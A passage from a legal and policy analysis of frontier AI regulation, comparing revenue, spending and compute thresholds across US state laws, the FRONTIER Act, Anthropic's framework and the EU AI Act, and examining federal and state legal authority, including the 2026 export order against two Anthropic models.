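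The bill's definition is also broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it does not limit the spending to general-purpose models. If a carmaker had trained one frontier model, its research on driver-assistance software would probably count too. The total includes security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on safety moves closer to the threshold for the heavier duties.

A company might try to divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating related companies as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious. This seems right for a company as well known as Google. A statute can make the rule clearer by counting affiliates, meaning companies under common control,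 together.

### The tests compared

The tests differ in the kind of money they count, the period they cover and whether they include affiliates. Each applies only to developers that also meet a computing threshold, which is 10^26 operations in the laws and the bill and 10^25 in Anthropic's framework.

| Law or proposal | Money test | Period | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year | Included |
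| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Revenue above $50 million **and** AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months | Included |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Revenue above $5 billion **and** AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months | Included |
| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million **or** AI research spending above $1 billion | One year | Not mentioned |

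California's $500 million revenue threshold came from a compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later analysis by the same committee lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace this spending test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The change narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act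 to Align More Closely with California*.

Anthropic has changed its figures too. Its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave revenue of about $100 million as one possible threshold and research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year as another. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the revenue figure to $500 million and kept the research figure at $1 billion. Baker Botts repeats the 2026 figures in its account of Anthropic's private draft bill but attributes them to the framework, so the bill's thresholds may differ.

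Ball and Ramakrishnan expect revenue and spending thresholds to need revising less often than computing thresholds, because companies change more slowly than models. The fivefold increases in revenue thresholds are weak evidence against this view, since political opposition was the main cause in California.

Missing the money test has different consequences in each text. Under the state laws, a frontier developer still has basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each of which adds to the one below:

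- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large developer also publishes a safety framework, registers with the government and hires an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer also hires a licensed outside organisation to judge, on an ongoing basis, whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

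Anthropic's framework has no lower tier for developers. A company that misses both of its money tests has none of these duties.

### Three companies under each test

Suppose three companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations, and their finances have stayed the same for three years.

Tarn is a research lab with rich investors. It has no products or revenue, but it spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research.

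Welby is a profitable insurance company with $8 billion in yearly revenue. It trained one large model to handle claims, spends $150 million a year on AI and earns nothing from selling it.

Orrin is a small AI company that belongs to an oil group. It earns $10 million a year from its model and spends $400 million a year on AI development. The rest of the group has $30 billion in yearly revenue and does no AI work.

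| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Welby | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Orrin | Heavier duties | "Large" developer | Not covered |

Under the state laws, Welby has to publish a safety framework and Tarn doesn't, even though Tarn spends ten times as much on AI. New York's original spending test would probably have covered Tarn but not Welby, because Tarn would easily have spent $100 million on training, while Welby's single run could have cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

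Tarn's spending over 36 months is $4.5 billion, more than four times the amount the FRONTIER Act requires for its large tier. Tarn still falls outside the tier because it doesn't have the required revenue of more than $50 million. Welby has $24 billion in revenue over the period but falls short on AI spending, at $450 million. Orrin meets both requirements, with $1.2 billion in spending and its parent's revenue counted.

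Whether Orrin falls in the large tier depends on how a court reads one definition. California counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. If the oil company owned Orrin directly, a literal reading would leave out the parent's revenue. Orrin's own revenue over 36 months is $30 million, which is too little for the large tier. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

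Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would change all three results. Tarn would become a large developer because of its spending. Welby and Orrin would become *very* large developers because of their own or their parent company's revenue. An insurer that trained one model would need the same continuing outside review as the biggest AI companies.

Anthropic's framework can use "or" without covering Welby because its revenue test counts only money earned from AI. If it used "and" instead, it would no longer cover Tarn, leaving none of the three companies covered. The framework also doesn't mention affiliates, which could matter for a company like Orrin. If the oil group set up a second AI company that spent $700 million a year on research, the group would spend $1.1 billion in total, but neither company would meet the spending test by itself.

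The FRONTIER Act would work better if its large tier used the spending test alone. That tier would then cover Tarn and Orrin and leave Welby with the basic duties. The sponsors' summary does not explain why a lab that has spent $1 billion on AI should have to publish a safety framework only if it also has revenue. But the revenue threshold is low, so Tarn would soon be covered once it began selling. Under the bill, the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month, and once the law had been in force for a year, a developer entering the large tier would have 90 days to publish its framework. Under the state laws, Tarn could earn $499 million a year and never have to publish one.

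### Whether the tiers favour established companies

A common complaint about safety rules is that they help dominant companies. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year in staff, reports and audits. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

A threshold can also discourage growth. The blog post *More on SB 53*, which opposes the law, compares its revenue test with France's rules for firms with fifty employees and warns that such cut-offs can reduce the number of companies that might grow to challenge the leaders. The post also objects that SB 53 counts revenue from any line of business. It cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and shops, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would face the heavier duties if it built its own frontier model.

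The usual reply is that small developers are exempt from the costly duties, so the burden falls mainly on the leading companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold also saves time for the few officials who understand the technology. Even *More on SB 53* accepts a practical case for the exemption, since it may stop the law from protecting large companies against new competitors. It also predicts that most companies outside the AI industry will license another company's model, which SB 53 allows them to do without becoming frontier developers.

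The reply works well for a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It is weaker for a mid-sized company, which has to build a compliance department that its larger rivals already have. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. Much of the required work is therefore already routine for the leading developers.

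Still, a company would hardly stop growing at $499 million to save $5 million a year. It would have a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold if crossing it meant waiting for permission to release a model.

Anthropic's support for stricter rules invites suspicion because the company is already established. WIRED reports that Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting a threshold that included $500 million in annual revenue. The reporter answered that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could meet it, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. A rival like Tarn should worry about Anthropic's spending test because it would have to pay for outside evaluators before it had earned anything.

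Audits are a separate problem because few organisations know how to examine a frontier developer. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors needed time to grow. California legislators later dropped the requirement, but Illinois kept an audit requirement for large developers, starting in 2028. If there are too few auditors by then, they may choose to work for the companies that pay most and have hired them before.

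The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed rules out any auditor that has a financial interest in the developer, or in which the developer has a financial interest. This further reduces the number of eligible auditors. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most demanding outside review for very large developers, so only a few companies would need the scarcest experts. Every large developer would still need a yearly compliance audit.

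The harm from a shortage of auditors depends on what happens to a developer that can't find one. In Illinois, it could face a penalty. One enforcement option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency prohibit further releases until the developer completed an independent evaluation, so a queue for evaluators could keep a competitor's product off the market. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry does not exist yet. It suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, and a government agency that could eventually do evaluations itself. A legislature that lets an agency block releases should also let a developer release its model if it applied for an evaluation in time and no evaluator was available, unless there is evidence of serious danger.

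### A small company with a dangerous model

Conversely, critics also object that revenue and spending tests exempt companies whose models may be just as dangerous. *More on SB 53* points out that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Tarn's lack of customers, for example, would not deter thieves who wanted its model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about shell companies. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for the models those rules would not cover. Strict controls on who may own or use a powerful model could threaten personal liberty, and might not work for long without cooperation between countries.

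In a note, they mention a possible backup rule that could cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, whatever the developer's budget. They would draft it cautiously because experts still disagree about what counts as evidence of such abilities. Anthropic also suggests adding a capability threshold over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The lower tiers already cover part of the gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn would have to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody was hurt, and the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency power to suspend its work on a model. But Tarn would have no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, so officials might learn about a weakness only after the theft. Since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also afford to protect the resulting model, a legislature could require basic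 security from every frontier developer and require the yearly audit only from the largest ones.

None of this would help with Marlow's distilled model, which falls below every frontier threshold. To prepare for a world with many such models, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using the most advanced AI. Anthropic's framework also proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates".

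## Legal authority over developers that do no business with the government

A threshold is useless if the body that sets it has no legal authority over the companies it covers. Calder has no government contract, so any safety duty on it needs another legal basis.

| Legal basis | Does it reach Calder? | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's commerce power | Yes, once Congress passes a law | Almost any safety duty that respects constitutional rights |
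| Defense Production Act survey power | Yes | Reports and records |
| Federal procurement power | Only as a supplier or subcontractor | Terms connected with government buying |
| Export controls | Yes, when its technology goes to foreigners | Licences |
| State police power | Yes, if it does business in the state | Safety duties, unless federal law overrides them |
| Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty | Yes, if it puts a model on the EU market | The duties in the AI Act |

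### Congress's power over commerce

Every federal law must rest on a power that the US Constitution gives Congress. For AI, the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, which the Supreme Court has read broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing across the country could affect the national market. Regulating Calder is much easier to justify, because it rents chips, hires staff and sells subscriptions across state lines.

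The power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because the law required no connection between the gun and interstate commerce. Congress passed the ban again with that requirement added, and federal appeals courts have upheld it.

The FRONTIER Act takes the same precaution. The U.S. Congress text defines a foundation model as one that someone makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce". A frontier developer is an entity that operates in such commerce and has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party in such commerce. None of these definitions mentions government customers.

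The wording may not cover a model that is still being trained. Suppose Calder begins its first frontier training run on March 1. The bill is meant to cover Calder from that day, but nobody has yet made the model available or used it, so Calder could argue that it has no foundation model and therefore no frontier model. If it succeeded, that argument would defeat part of the bill's emergency power, which extends to development. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids the problem by covering systems meant *for* use in commerce. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could do the same, or they could add models whose development affects commerce, since courts read "affecting commerce" more broadly than "in commerce".

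### Reports under the Defense Production Act

A president who doesn't want to wait for Congress must rely on an existing statute. President Biden's 2023 order used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. The section lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The company doesn't need to have a government contract. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

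The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to give the Commerce Department their training plans, their safety test results, and information about who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was starting to implement the requirement in January 2024. The companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Commerce later proposed requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

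Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release. Section 705 could help officials find out whether a system is safe, but it gives them no power to stop a release if the results are bad. Its connection to frontier safety is also debatable. A study of whether the military can rely on American AI fits the statute quite well, and better than a general programme for protecting the public from chatbots. No court decided the question before the order ended.

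Another president could revive the reports without a vote in Congress while Section 705 is in force, but the section expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

The same Act gives the president a stronger power to require a business to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of others. That might force Calder to supply the army, but it would be poorly suited to making Calder's public model safer.

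### The limits of purchasing power

The president sets government-wide purchasing policy under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which aims at economical and efficient buying. Courts have disagreed about how far this power extends, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In September 2021, President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. His lawyers argued that healthy workers would make contractors more efficient. Federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority under the Act, because a public health measure was too far removed from purchasing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in April 2023, but Biden ended it the next month, and the court later vacated its ruling because the dispute was over.

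These cases suggest how far an AI clause could go. Requiring a supplier to protect an agency's data, as the GSA clause does, is an ordinary purchasing condition. If GSA required the supplier to test every model it makes for help with biological weapons, including models it sells only to the public, a judge might consider that requirement closer to the vaccine order. Even the Ninth Circuit's reading would not cover Calder, because the order applied only to contractors and subcontractors.

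The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company tried to limit how the military could use its models, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). A federal judge in California ruled in August that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

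Losing government business can hurt a company badly, but withholding that business is a poor way to impose safety duties. A similar designation would not make Calder's model safer. It would cost Calder nothing directly, though some of its customers might have to stop using the model in their own military work.

### The export order against two Anthropic models

Export controls gave the Trump administration much more immediate power over a developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Fable 5 was a public version, with extra safeguards, of Mythos 5, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities.

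On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the action followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow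 and the risks were no different from those of models already on sale.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining requirements on June 30. The letters spanned 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

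#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was broader, applying to every foreigner in the world.

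Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

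The second ground fits badly with an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that concern.

Both grounds also depend on whether a person who sends a question to a model and reads its answer has received an export. American export law treats some events inside the country as exports. If Calder showed a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer in Chicago, the law would treat this as a "deemed export" to Brazil. But the engineer would have received the design itself, whereas a customer who asks Calder's model for a poem never sees the model's weights or code.

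For years, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown identifies three BIS opinions with this advice, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

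Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might argue that access could eventually transfer the technology, since a foreign laboratory could use a model's answers for distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards, with considerable effort, from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

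The essay also considers a more convincing theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology. If Calder's model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled weapon part, export law could cover those instructions regardless of who or what wrote them. But Lutnick's letter restricted both models entirely, without identifying any such answers.

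No judge ruled on any of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

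Another company could sue over a similar order, but the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual federal law on judicial review. The company would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce also faces few checks inside the government. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

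#### What export law could do to Calder

Lutnick's order did not depend on any contract with Anthropic, so Commerce could send the same letter to Calder. Calder would then have to establish the nationality or immigration status of every user, including employees of its American customers. If it couldn't, it would have to shut the model down at home as well. This gives officials a lot of bargaining power even if their legal theory is weak, because a developer may lose weeks of business before a court rules. Emil Michael's threat to use such controls again relies on this pressure.

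Export law is still a bad substitute for a general duty. If Calder served only Americans, Commerce would have no export to license, however dangerous the model was. Commerce also has no published threshold for when a model is dangerous enough to need a licence. The Biden administration set one in January 2025, in a rule that controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control for all models that have them.

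The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and Commerce would have to justify the order at that hearing. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

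These protections are better than those Anthropic had in June, but a developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A provisional order could therefore last more than twice as long as the June suspension without an ordinary court challenge.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter might still fall outside this limit, because Lutnick's stated legal ground was the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services. A later Secretary could cite the same ground and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. If Congress wants to prevent this, the bill should cover any order that stops Americans from using a model for safety reasons, whatever statute the official cites.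 Anthropic's draft bill would limit officials further by requiring a judge to approve any suspension first.

### State power over companies elsewhere

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, so they do not need a power listed in the U.S. Constitution to pass a safety law. California can therefore require Calder to publish a safety framework without showing that AI is commerce or that Calder sells to the state.

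The main difficulty is that Calder may have its offices, chips and most of its customers elsewhere. Under a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have long read the Constitution's Commerce Clause to restrict state laws that interfere with interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the pigs were raised. Pork producers objected that California, which raises few pigs, was dictating how farmers in Iowa built their barns. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it controls business elsewhere in practice. The constitutional limit on state regulation of interstate trade mainly targets laws that favour a state's own companies over outsiders.

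A law can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why, and a majority wanted to keep the test in some form.

Frontier laws look fairly safe from challenge under these rules. It would be hard to call SB 53 protectionist, because its threshold of 10^26 operations is the same for developers in California and Texas, and many of the covered companies are Californian. Publishing a framework is a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The Illinois audit costs more and would be easier to attack under *Pike*, though the state could argue that preventing mass deaths is a large possible benefit.

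A company with no connection to the state would have a better case against being regulated. California defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and does not mention where. If Calder trained its model in Texas and refused all customers in California, a court would probably rule that California could not regulate it. Illinois avoids most of this problem by tying its ban to building, releasing or running a model in the state.

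The closest test so far involved a different kind of law, Colorado's SB24-205, which required AI developers and users to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and the like. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law would apply to a system anywhere if it affected a single Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump ordered such challenges in December 2025, according to Proskauer Rose's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on it. No court appears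 to have ruled on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois either.

### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also say expressly which state laws a statute displaces. A president cannot displace state laws alone, which has limited what the Trump administration can achieve without Congress.

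Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts so far to override state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, since a policy statement does not have the force of law, but a court could find that a state rule conflicts with the FTC Act.

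Political pressure can work without legal authority. Utah legislators considered HB 286, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the frontier laws. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "unfixable". It then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

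A federal statute would be far more powerful. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But a state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acted were not "new", and so are not barred.

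The bill also displaces state rules before its own replacements are ready. If it became law on March 1, 2027, California could not enforce its framework requirement after that date, but large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish the framework required by federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, made a similar complaint about the bill's system of outside reviewers, which it expects to take years to build. ARI also objected that the preemption has no end date.

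The clause limiting state rules on incident reports covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If thieves stole the weights of Marlow's small distilled model, Marlow would have no federal duty to report the theft, and a state might be unable to require a report under a law aimed at AI developers. This gap looks like a drafting accident, but it would affect the kind of model that computing thresholds already miss.

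Supporters of preemption say that companies need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws in 2025. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger for state AI laws in general than for the frontier laws, which share almost identical definitions and exempt small businesses from the heavier duties.

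Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, gave the opposing view on the same panel. He would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a long freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, included a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as cooperative federalism because state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

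Trahan's newer plan would preserve state laws that are more protective than federal law, which reduces this danger but raises a hard question for judges. If California required a weaker safety framework than the federal one but faster incident reports, a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Comparing each duty separately would be easier to apply and would let California keep its faster deadline.

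### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment binds both Congress and the states. It protects companies from some requirements to speak as well as from censorship. xAI objected to Colorado's law on both grounds, saying that the law would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, said about contested subjects and that the disclosure duties compelled it to speak. The first objection matters less for the frontier laws, which do not tell a developer what its model should say about politics or fairness. The second is more relevant, because SB 53 requires Calder to write about catastrophic risk and publish the result.

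The Supreme Court is usually suspicious of compelled speech, but it makes an exception for some commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Warning labels and ingredient lists are familiar examples.

The most difficult precedents for California come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In 2024 it found that two California reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The other required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a safety framework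 similarly forces it to give opinions about a disputed danger.

The best reply is that those laws dealt with other people's lawful speech, while frontier laws deal mainly with physical harm and security. A report on whether a model can help make a pathogen, or whether a thief could copy the model, is more like a chemical plant's accident plan than a policy on hate speech. The government also has a very strong interest in preventing mass deaths. SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, and they give some of the information to officials confidentially instead of publishing it.

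This reply is strongest for facts, such as test results and thefts of model weights. It is weaker for a requirement that Calder explain how seriously it takes a risk that its managers believe is imaginary. A cautious legislature could ask which tests the developer ran, what the results were and what safeguards it used, and leave the developer's opinions out of the public report. Calder could object to this too, but its objection would be similar to a drug company's objection to reporting side effects.

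The First Amendment also affects executive orders that limit access. Legion argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the president's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review calls those powers an even weaker basis for the June action than export law, partly because of this exclusion.

### The EU's reach beyond Europe

The European Union can legislate only where its member states have given it power by treaty. For most of the AI Act, it used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market work. The reasoning is that if France and Germany each wrote their own AI rules, a company would struggle to sell the same product in both countries.

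The EU can use Article 114 to make people safer only if the law also has a real market purpose. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to improve trade between member states. The EU may act before national laws diverge if they are likely to. The AI Act is probably valid under Article 114, because it replaces a likely mixture of national rules with one set and lets products that comply move freely.

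The Act applies to foreign providers when they enter the EU market. Before placing a general-purpose model on that market, a provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. The European Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €600 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €18 million, even if it earns only a small part of that turnover in Europe.

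Calder could avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. An American state can more easily impose duties on a company that trains a dangerous model within its borders but never sells it.

### Exceptions for government and military work

Working for a government can reduce a developer's duties under a general law. The definitions of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity. If Calder started selling its model to the US Army, its safety framework would not have to cover the risk that the army lawfully uses the model in a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage, but Calder would still have to consider the risk that a criminal uses the model for the same attack.

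The exclusion covers an activity, so it does not free the developer from the rest of the law. Calder would still have to protect the weights and report a theft. It is somewhat unclear whether the exclusion covers contractors, since it mentions activity of the federal government but not work that a private company does on its behalf. The exclusion would not cover a lawful operation by the French army.

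The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay publishing its report on a model if confidentiality obligations cover the deployment for reasons of security or national security. The developer may send the report to a Commerce official and wait to publish it until it releases the model more widely. Until then, outside researchers do not get the information.

The exclusion in the EU's AI Act is broader in that it covers work by private companies, but narrower in that it covers only AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states kept responsibility for national security when they signed the EU treaties. If Calder built a targeting system that only the French army used, the Act would not apply to that system. If Calder also sold the underlying model to French businesses, it would have the usual duties for the model. If the army lent the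 system to a civilian hospital, the Act would apply to that use.

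## How well computing, spending and tests identify dangerous models

A coverage threshold can leave out a dangerous model or include a harmless one. Nobody can directly measure how often each happens, because no model has yet caused a disaster on the scale the laws describe, so there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check a threshold against. Researchers mostly use scores on general tests of ability instead. These are reasonable for a first look, but a model that does well in chemistry exams may still be of little use to someone trying to make nerve gas.

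### Counting the models above each line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, searched company announcements and public leaderboards for models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 it had found 33, and it could not rule out another 22. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26.

These counts are rough because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch rated nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It based many of the others on scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations could therefore easily be above or below the American threshold.

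Some of the models on the list look like false alarms. The list includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are not much help to a person growing a pathogen, although Epoch calls those entries speculative. It also includes the original GPT-4 from 2023, which will always be above 10^25 even though much smaller models have since outperformed it.

No model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is on the list. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 with extra reinforcement learning, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch thinks training o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations.

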